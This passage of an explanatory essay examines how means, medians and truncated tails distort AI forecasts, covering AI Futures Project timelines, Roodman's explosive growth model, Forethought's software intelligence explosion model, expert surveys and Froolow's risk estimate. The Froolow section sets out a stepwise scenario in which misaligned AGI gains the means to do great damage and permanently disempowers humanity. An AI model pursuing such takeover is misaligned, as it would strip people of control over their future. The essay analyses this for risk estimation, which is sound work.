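The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on trends in what AI systems can do instead of comparisons with the brain. The December 2025 version of its model extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and adjusts for changes in computing power, research staff and automation. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace every coder at a company building AGI.

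Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, got a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062 when he ran the model with his own inputs. He then used his judgement to adjust for errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. This made the median about a year and a half later and the 90th percentile 23 years later, giving the mid-2032 and 2085 figures quoted earlier.

Part of the long tail comes from the structure of the model. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in computing power and staff slows in later years, so a forecast that shifts later also spreads over more years. As a rule of thumb, the project expects a trend to last about as long as it already has, and it would not confidently extrapolate the coding trend for thirty years. Its simulations nevertheless run "into the 2050s and onward". The latest dates affect the mean most,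 but they come from the years for which the forecasters trust the model least.

That description gives no final year and no date for runs that never reach the milestone. The published percentiles don't either, so readers can use them to test only Lifland's median, which a cap at any later date would not change.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts twice in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be, one based on the speedup that programmers get from AI and the other on the revenue of AI companies. The three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three and concede that they may have been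 unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement also concerns the middle of the distribution, so it is little help in estimating the tail.

The August update also changed the question by assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for governments slowing it down. This removes one reason advanced AI might arrive late or never, but a mean calculated from the new forecasts would no longer be an expected arrival date in the actual world.

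Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. The median arrival date is before 2030 in both versions, but the probability of arrival after January 2035 roughly doubles.

Halstead limited the delay between the automated coder and a later milestone, AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each simulated run gets a maximum delay of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability. He added these caps because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production, and he thinks that automation would make delays of more than five years quite unlikely. The mean can still be infinite, because one of the four settings has no limit. If a run's delay would be 100 years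 without a cap, its average across the four settings is (2 + 5 + 10 + 100) / 4, or about 29 years. The average is about 254 years if the uncapped delay is 1,000 years, and infinite if the milestone would never arrive. The median is 7.5 years in all three cases.

Several other choices do move the median. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the December model extrapolates an accelerating trend, and replacing it with an exponential one delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. The December model's median for full coding automation was also three to five years later than the project's previous model's, mainly because of modelling changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, if computing power and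 algorithms keep improving at current rates.

### Kokotajlo's published distribution

Kokotajlo co-authored *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. He publishes his whole probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year (the mode) is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 90th percentile is after 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which argues that people should plan for the full range of dates.

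Journalists have confused these summaries. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the *Guardian* and other newspapers for comparing the forecasters' old mode with a date from the new model. That date came from a single run with every input set to its median, and the result of such a run can differ from the median of all the runs. The run also used Lifland's inputs, but the articles presented the date as Kokotajlo's view. Actual medians can also move a long way. In the project's own record, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by January 2026.

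Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. If 14 of those last 24 percentage points fall before 2050 and the other ten fall later, the mean is roughly 2035 when the dates in the latest 10% average 2060. It rises to 2039 when they average 2100, 2049 when they average 2200 and 2079 when they average 2500. The median is 2030 in every case.

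The size of this tail is also uncertain. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, which would put his 90th percentile before 2050, not after it. The two figures may come from different versions of the forecast or use slightly different definitions. Adding four percentage points to the tail raises the mean by about two years if the late outcomes average 2100, but by about 18 years if they average 2500.

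Ord's own forecast is wider. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median arrival date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. A lognormal that matches his median and the upper end of that interval has a mean wait of roughly 50 years, while a log-logistic that matches the same two points has a mean of roughly 330 years.

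### What happens when late runs are dropped

All these tests of the median kept the late runs and changed only their dates. If a modeller instead truncates the distribution by discarding every run that has no date by the end of the simulation, the median moves too. Expert surveys that ask about timing only on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 have a similar effect. The table shows the effect of truncation on five of the forecasts above, calculated where necessary by spreading probability evenly between published percentiles. The last column shows how much the mean increases if the late runs are kept and their average date moves a century later.

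| Forecast | Share of late runs | Median with late runs kept | Median with late runs dropped | Added to the mean per extra century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, from 2026 | 49% after 2100 | 2096 | 2050 | 49 years |
| Davidson's central estimate, AGI | 80% after 2100 or never | after 2100 | about 2047 | 80 years |
| Full takeoff model, full automation | 11% after 2100 or never | 2043 | about 2041 | 11 years |
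| Lifland, automated coder | 10% after 2085 | mid-2032 | about half a year earlier | 10 years |
| Kokotajlo, expert-level AI | 10% after 2050 | 2030 | about half a year earlier | 10 years |

Dropping the late runs moves the median by at most two years in the last three rows, but by decades in the first two, because about half the probability or more lies beyond the cut in those rows. A reader who saw only the truncated median of 2047 for Davidson's estimate would think it was a fairly confident forecast of AGI by mid-century, even though his inputs gave AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving before 2100.

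## Models that forecast growth and the speed of AI progress

An economy that grows faster as it gets larger can reach infinite output on a finite date. Some models of long-run economic growth have this property, and so do models in which AI systems improve their own software. To get a finite mean from these models, a modeller has to add an upper limit, and the mean then depends on the limit she chooses.

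### How growth reaches infinity in finite time

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted such a model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its terms for random shocks and depreciation, his equation sets the growth rate of output y equal to s × y^B, where s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially, but if B is positive, the growth rate rises with output.

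The solution is y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B), where y₀ is initial output and t is time in years. The expression in brackets falls by sB every year. When it reaches zero, output is infinite, which Roodman calls an explosion. This happens after y₀^(−B) / (sB) years, or 1 / (B × g), where g is the initial growth rate.

Roodman estimates that B is 0.552 and s is 0.000147, with output in billions of 1990 dollars. World output in 2019 was $73,640bn, so the equation gives a growth rate of 7.1% and an explosion 25 years later, in 2044. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 47%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. The first takes 8.1 years, the second 5.5 and the third 3.7. The lengths of infinitely many doublings add up to about 25 years, which is why output in the equation becomes infinite in 2044.

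The 7.1% is well above the actual growth rate, which was 2.9% in 2019 in Roodman's data. An economy that started from 2.9% with the same B would explode in about 2081. Roodman acknowledges that growth since 1960 has increasingly fallen short of what the model predicts from earlier history. The forecast therefore assumes that the slowdown is temporary, which the data can't yet confirm.

An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and projected that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

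### An infinite mean and a finite median

Roodman's full model adds random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, so each run is a different possible history. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, three years later than in the equation without shocks. The 95% interval extends 16 years on either side, and the chance that output never explodes is about 10^−69. These figures assume the equation is correct. Even within the model, the median ranges from 2041 to 2073 depending on which observations he includes.

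Roodman gives a formula for the share of runs that have exploded by any date. The table shows this share under his central estimates, along with the median and mean of world output as multiples of 2019 output.

| Year | Share of runs that have exploded | Median output | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 in 17 million | 2.5 | infinite |
| 2035 | 0.2% | 4.7 | infinite |
| 2040 | 8% | 13 | infinite |
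| 2045 | 37% | about 150 | infinite |
| 2050 | 70% | infinite | infinite |

An average that includes an infinite value is infinite, however unlikely that value is. In some runs of this model, output becomes infinite almost immediately after 2019, so mean output is infinite at every later date. The median stays finite until 2047, when output has become infinite in half the runs. The 95th percentile becomes infinite in about 2039 and the 5th in about 2059.

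Discarding the exploded runs does not make the mean finite. Output is proportional to T^(−1/B), where T is the time left before the explosion, so a run that is 3.6 times closer to its explosion has ten times the output. The chance of exceeding a very high level of output therefore falls by a factor of only 3.6 each time that level rises tenfold. This is a Pareto tail with an exponent of B, or 0.55, which is too low for a finite mean.

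Simulating these runs on a computer might still give a finite average. Roodman notes that a simulation with finite time steps never reaches infinity and stops only when output is too large for the software to store. The average would depend on the length of the time step and the largest number the computer can hold, neither of which has anything to do with the economy.

Roodman plots his projections as a median with percentile bands. His appendix derives a mean, but for output raised to the power −B. That quantity falls to zero as output explodes, so its mean is finite. When he calculates the median explosion date, he assigns an infinite date to runs that never explode. With his longest data series, which begins in 1 million BCE, 98% of runs from the starting point never explode, so even the median date is infinite.

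### Physical limits on output

Roodman does not expect infinite output, and he takes an infinity in a model as a sign that the model omits something that could safely be ignored at lower levels of output. He discusses three such omissions. The equations treat growth as continuous and assume that every advance spreads instantly, which may be a fair approximation when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. They also fix how people divide output between consumption and investment, although people would probably change that division if growth became explosive. And they ignore physics, which ties output on Earth to the useful energy available from the sun and the planet's interior.

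Correcting the first omission makes output finite, but Roodman concedes that output would still become "stupendously big". A physical limit would make the mean finite, but a modeller would have to convert a limit on energy into a limit on dollars. That conversion is uncertain because, as Roodman observes, the value of output depends on what consumers want.

The mean depends heavily on the assumed limit on output. If output cannot exceed a thousand times its 2019 level, the 8% of runs that have exploded by 2040 add about 80 times 2019 output to the mean for that year. If the limit is a million times the 2019 level, they add about 80,000 times 2019 output. The median is 13 times 2019 output in both cases.

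Limits could also make output collapse. Roodman simulates an imaginary economy with several inputs, in which output accelerates over thousands of years and then explodes. When he lets production use up natural resources, output still accelerates at first but falls to zero once the resources run out. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to the shortage. Still, an observer who had seen only the acceleration would have trouble telling which economy she was in, even though mean output after the take-off is infinite in the first and zero in the second.

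### A software intelligence explosion

Models of AI progress can use the same mathematics on a much shorter timescale. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden model what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company, and that each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. Better software makes these systems more productive, so they improve the software faster, while computing power stays fixed.

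The initial speed-up is the first of three main inputs. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled in quality every three months, and that automation makes progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days.

The second input, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much it helps to have more researchers working in parallel. Doublings therefore get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median values of r and p, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months.

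The third input, the distance to what Forethought calls effective limits, prevents this. Forethought puts the ceiling on software efficiency between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. The ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it, because each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r is zero at the ceiling. With a starting r of 1.2, progress accelerates for the first 17% of the distance, then slows as r drops below 1. With a starting r of 3.6, it accelerates for the first 72%.

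Forethought says its estimate of the ceiling involves "a fair amount of guesswork". The estimate starts from human learning, which, on Forethought's assumptions, is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient than the training of the first fully automated researchers. It then adds possible improvements on human learning, such as more and better data, learning rules that a biological brain cannot use, and direct sharing of information between copies of an AI system. These add up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice.

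That judgement has a large effect on the mean. When runs that reach the ceiling are equally likely to have any ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, their median efficiency gain is 10^11 and their mean gain is about 4 × 10^14. If Forethought had kept the original figure of 14, the range would have been 6 to 20, the median would have been 100 times higher, and the mean would have been about 7,000 times higher.

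### Moving the ceiling

The effect on the full model is less obvious because most runs don't reach the ceiling within a year. A simplified version gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It fixes the initial speed-up at 8 and p at 0.3, and starts r at one of five equally likely values, the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of Forethought's distribution. Forethought treats an order of magnitude of efficiency as a year of AI progress at the recent pace. It attributes half of recent progress to software, so one order of magnitude corresponds to two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The table shows the efficiency gain after one year, in orders of magnitude, for each starting value of r.

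| Ceiling | r = 0.50 | r = 0.77 | r = 1.20 | r = 1.86 | r = 2.89 | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2,400 times | 240,000 times |
| 11 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 27,000 times | 12 billion times |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 12.9 | 15.4 | 160,000 times | 500 trillion times |

Raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude multiplies the mean by about two billion and the median by about 65. Nearly all of the mean comes from the run with the highest r, which ends the year at or near the ceiling. The median comes from the run with an r of 1.2, which ends well short of the ceiling. A higher ceiling still raises the median because r then falls more slowly.

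A factor of 65 is far smaller than two billion, but it is still large. Changes to the tail hardly moved the median in the loss example. The median is much less stable here because the ceiling affects every run from the first doubling onwards. Keeping r constant until software hit the ceiling would give a different result, and Forethought accepts that its assumption about how r falls could easily be wrong in either direction.

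The time limit also matters. After ten years instead of one, the median gain is 4.8 orders of magnitude with the lowest ceiling and 9.5 with the highest, which is about 40,000 times as large. With no time limit, every run reaches the ceiling, because getting there takes a finite number of doublings and each takes a finite time. The median then equals the ceiling. This result has little practical meaning, because with an r of 1.2 and the lowest ceiling, the last doubling alone takes more than five million years.

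Without a ceiling, r would never fall, and any run with r above 1.18 would reach infinity within the first year. Just over half of Forethought's distribution for r lies above that value, so both the median and the mean gain after one year would be infinite.

The choice of units also makes a large difference. If a forecaster averages the orders of magnitude in the table instead of the gains themselves, the mean rises only from 3.6 to 7.4 as the ceiling goes from 6 to 16. This average may be right for someone who thinks each tenfold gain in efficiency matters about as much as the last, but it would be wrong for someone interested in a quantity that grows in proportion to efficiency, such as the number of AI systems a company can run on its chips.

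### Probabilities of fast progress

Forethought's main result is a set of probabilities that AI progress will reach given amounts, rather than a mean or median gain. It measures progress in years at the recent pace. The full model, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a 57% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are 41% and 12%. Forethought advises readers to trust at most one significant figure.

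The simplified version shows why the three-year figure hardly depends on the ceiling. Three of the five runs gain at least 3 orders of magnitude whether the ceiling is 6, 11 or 16. Even the lowest ceiling is twice the threshold, so the result depends on the initial speed-up and on whether r is high enough to keep progress going. In the full model too, the ceiling lowers the three-year probability only slightly.

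The ten-year figure is much more sensitive to the ceiling. None of the five runs gains 10 orders of magnitude with a ceiling of 6, one does with a ceiling of 11, and two do with a ceiling of 16. The probability is therefore 0%, 20% or 40%, depending on the ceiling, which Forethought describes as a massive remaining uncertainty.

One of Forethought's own variants shows a similar pattern. It starts the simulation earlier, when AI is only beginning to speed up research. This raises both r and the distance to the ceiling, which becomes 9 to 19 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 57% to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%.

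Neither version allows for a radically new approach to AI, or for current methods to stop working soon after automation begins, so Forethought expects its model to underestimate both tails. It thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, far above its highest ceiling, or a new approach that makes great progress without such gains. It considers a new approach more likely, but the model cannot represent one, whatever ceiling is chosen.

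## Expert surveys and estimates of catastrophe risk

Survey answers can have an absurd mean even before anyone builds a model from them. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a project of the research group AI Impacts, asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will reach various milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question was how many years would pass before there was a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the point at which developers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

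A few answers must account for nearly all of that mean. The 85th percentile was 200 years, so the highest 15% of answers must average more than 5 million years. Even a single answer could have produced the same mean, for example if 499 of 500 people had said 70 years and the other had said 392 million. Someone who gives such a number presumably means "hardly ever" and could as easily have added another zero, which would have raised the mean to 7.8 million years.

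The table shows the answers to this question and to a similar one about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Years until a given chance of the milestone | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
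| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| Full automation of labour, 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |

Half of the respondents were instead asked for the probability of full automation of labour within 10, 20 and 50 years. For 50 years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 25%. This gap is also large, but nobody can answer more than 100%, so one person in a group of 500 can move the mean by at most 0.2 percentage points. Asking for probabilities also tends to produce later forecasts. The median answer put a 10% chance at 50 years, compared with 40 years among respondents who were asked for years.

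### From three answers to one curve

Analysts combine the two halves of the survey by turning each respondent's three answers into a complete probability curve and then merging the curves. Both steps require assumptions that the respondents never saw.

The survey's earlier analysts fitted gamma distributions, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable parameters. A gamma curve can match any two of a respondent's answers, but usually not all three. The analysts picked the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%. Sometimes the chosen curve matched two answers exactly and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski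 thinks more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with interpolated ones that pass through all three answers. He also tried other standard families and a measure of error that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. None of this changed the combined curve much. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. Part of the explanation may be that the respondents disagreed so much that, at almost any date, many of their individual curves are very close to 0% or 100%, and reshaping those curves makes no visible difference to the group's result.

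The mean of an individual forecast still depends on the family of distributions fitted to it. Suppose a respondent gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 9 years, 50% within 60 and 90% within 200. A gamma curve fits these answers almost perfectly and has a mean of 87 years. If an analyst keeps that curve up to 200 years and replaces the rest with a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.1, the mean rises to about 276 years. With an exponent of 1, the mean is infinite, which is impossible for a gamma distribution.

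### Averaging people

How an analyst merges the curves matters much more. She can take the mean or median of the probabilities that respondents give for each year, or of the years they give for each probability.

A few enormous answers dominate the mean of the years, which puts the date for every probability of the event almost infinitely far away. The earlier analysts took the mean of the probabilities instead. Adamczewski took the median, which gives the same curve whether it is applied to years or probabilities. With an odd number of respondents, for example, the median probability for 2060 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of them have reached 30% by 2060, which is also when the median year for a 30% chance is 2060 or earlier.

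The mean and median of survey answers can differ widely. If five respondents give chances of 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90% for an early date, the mean is 31% and the median is 5%. If they give 2%, 70%, 99%, 100% and 100% for a much later date, the mean is 74% and the median is 99%. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median starts below the mean and eventually overtakes it, which makes the median curve steeper and the forecast look more confident.

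| Combined forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, interpolated curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row also merges the two questions, so the method of averaging explains only part of the difference, but it does explain how a date like 2843 can arise. By 2500, most respondents' curves for full automation of labour are close to 100%, while a sizeable minority are still far below it and lower the average. If more than a fifth of respondents thought full automation would never happen, the mean probability could never reach 80%. After 2110 the average curve rises only one percentage point every 24 years, so a small change in the sceptics' answers could move the 80% date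 by a century or more.

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and picked it for convenience. He is much surer that a single year is a poor summary. He recommends giving two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with the range of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

The wording of the question changed the forecast more than the choice of curve family did. The published 50% dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations (2110 in Adamczewski's recalculation), although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the survey. Six reported only the earlier date,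 one reported both, and 13 reported neither.

The date for occupations also moved more between rounds. The journal version of the survey paper gives 2164 as the date from the 2022 round. In the next round, that date was 48 years earlier, while the date for tasks was 13 years earlier.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new 50% dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, still a gap of 56 years. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

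### A median that leaves out the late dates

A median is less robust when the question truncates the forecast. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, which it surveys repeatedly, about AGI under a demanding definition, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the experts' median date at 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047 on the same condition.

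An expert who gave the two median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so her unconditional median is later than 2050. It is the date by which 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, of her pre-2100 probability has accumulated. If she spreads her remaining pre-2100 probability evenly between 2050 and 2100, the median is about 2062. If the chance of arrival in any year, given that AGI hasn't arrived yet, stays roughly constant from now on, the median is about 2059.

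The panel's unconditional median could be quite different, because the two median answers may come from different people. For example, three experts might give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 50%, with conditional dates of 2035, 2050 and 2080 respectively. If the probability after each date is spread evenly to 2100, their unconditional medians are about 2038, 2062 and 2100, and the panel's is 2062. If their conditional dates were instead 2080, 2035 and 2050 respectively, the published medians would still be 80% and 2050, but the panel's unconditional median would be about 2081.

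If the same experts answered both questions, restoring the late dates can't make any expert's median earlier, so the panel's median would still be 2050 or later.

The 80% is also a forecast of what the panelists will say, which isn't quite the same as a forecast of AGI. The institute has blurred this distinction before. The report originally presented the answers to a question about 2030 scenarios as an ordinary probability. A correction, recorded in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, states that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

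### Estimates of catastrophe

Probabilities of catastrophe don't have this problem with late dates, and their mean must lie between 0% and 100%. In the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that across three wordings of the question, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The shares of respondents above those two thresholds are enough to put the mean between 9% and 37%, whatever the shape of the tail.

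But averaging the probabilities by a method other than the mean can bring the tail problem back. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, gave a headline estimate of 1.6% for the risk that AGI, once invented, would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the risk at 15% and had said that an estimate below 3% would substantially change its plans.

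Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey followed a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the path to catastrophe into steps that must all happen. Froolow's version has six steps, given here with the average answer for each. There must be strong incentives to build and use AGI (97.2%). It must be much harder to build systems that pursue the intended goals than ones that merely look attractive to deploy (72.8%). Nobody deliberately tells the AI to do something catastrophic, which would count as misuse (62.5%). The AI gains the means to do great damage (85.1%) and scales up until it permanently disempowers humanity (57.0%). This disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe (87.2%). The product of the six averages is 18.7%.

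Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why humanity sees no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

The results cluster at the low end because a low answer reduces the product more than a high answer increases it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% reduces the product to 0.8%, while even raising that step to 100% increases the product only to 7.8%.

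### Where the 1.6% comes from

Froolow averaged the 5,000 results with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). To average n forecasts this way, an analyst multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the answer to a probability. Adamczewski compares the result with the arithmetic mean. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only slightly, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

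The arithmetic mean of Froolow's 5,000 results was 9.65%, six times the headline estimate. During the discussion of the essay, Froolow combined the same survey answers in two other ways, and the table includes those results too.

| Order of the calculation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step across people, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then average | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |
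| Multiply answers from randomly mixed people, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The 9.74% and the 9.65% are almost equal because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Spreading out the answers to each step while keeping their means the same therefore lowers the median and geometric mean of the results, but not the arithmetic mean.

Mixing answers from different respondents lowers the arithmetic mean from about 17.3% to 9.65%, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for every step and another gives 90%. Multiplying each respondent's six answers gives 0.0001% and 53%, which average 27%. If a computer instead picks one of the two respondents at random for each step, the mean is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. Critics considered this a serious flaw, since respondents who disagree this much probably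 hold different views of the whole problem. Froolow accepted that the method is fragile when answers are correlated, but thought the correlations in the survey were too weak to overturn the result.

Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, without the six steps. The geometric mean of odds of those estimates was 23.2%. The same averaging method gives 2.3% when an analyst multiplies respondents' answers to the six steps.

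The 1.6% depends on the lower tail much as a mean date depends on the upper tail. It is a geometric mean of odds, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, and a single result of 0% would make the mean zero. Froolow avoided this by changing every 0% answer to 1% and every 100% answer to 99%, reasoning that nobody meant to claim complete certainty. That is a reasonable reading of the answers, but the choice of 1% is arbitrary. If Froolow had changed one respondent's 0% on one step to 0.01% instead, about one in 42 of the products would have been a hundred times smaller, and the headline would have fallen from 1.6% to about 1.4%. The arithmetic mean would hardly have changed, and the median wouldn't have changed at all, because any product that includes a 1% step is already below the median of nearly 3%.

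In response to a reader's question, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. This average can't be applied to the larger AI Impacts survey without a similar adjustment, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones. When he set limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds was close to the arithmetic mean, but he thought the choice of limits was too subjective for a headline figure.

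### Bets, forecasts and distributions

Critics of the 1.6% estimate argued that nobody should bet on it. Suppose the risk of some event is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The arithmetic mean of the two risks is 10.05%, so a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $10.05 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a risk of about 1.6%, and someone who trusted it would sell tickets for $5 and lose about $5 on each in the long run. In Froolow's own results, 7.6% of the simulated risks were above 35%. Even if every other simulated risk were zero, the overall chance of catastrophe would be more than 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%.

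The comparison with aliens also fails here, because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were estimating a number of civilisations, which can have a large mean even if it is probably zero. Froolow's model produces a probability, and the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, is the probability of catastrophe.

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds recommend it for a different task, combining several people's opinions about one event. They cite two large comparisons of past forecasts in which it was more accurate than the mean or the median of the probabilities. It also gives the same result whether people pool their forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. For example, suppose two forecasters start at 10% and 90%, then see evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. If they pool with the arithmetic mean and then update, they go from 50% to 90%. If they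 update first, they reach 50% and 98.8%, which average to 74%. The geometric mean of odds gives 90% in either order. One prominent defender nevertheless recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true.

The dispute depends on what the 5,000 results represent. Froolow describes them as worlds that humanity might be living in, and if that is right, the critics are right to use the arithmetic mean. The accuracy argument has some force if the results are opinions, but no respondent held most of them. That argument applies more naturally to the answers respondents gave, which produce 18.7% or 23.2%.

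Froolow only weakly preferred the geometric mean, which gave the 1.6% estimate. The essay's main result was the whole distribution, in which the risk is slightly more likely than not to be below 3%, but a few simulated worlds are extremely dangerous. Froolow compared this to a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If the owner learns that the risk is 50% when a certain electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise, she should find out who did it before she buys expensive insurance. For AI, Froolow wanted more research on whether people could stop a system that was trying to disempower humanity, one of the questions whose answers best separated the dangerous simulated worlds from the safe ones.

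One critic objected that the same overall risk can be divided in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9% or 11%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of certain disaster. The house owner's division is useful because she can check who did the wiring. Froolow's division comes from differences between 42 people's answers, which may not correspond to anything research could settle in time.

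## Observed losses and measured capabilities

A modeller choosing a tail distribution for losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered epidemics can start from records of past attacks and epidemics. A finite record cannot by itself put an upper bound on the mean, but it can make some tail exponents more plausible than others.

### Estimating a tail exponent

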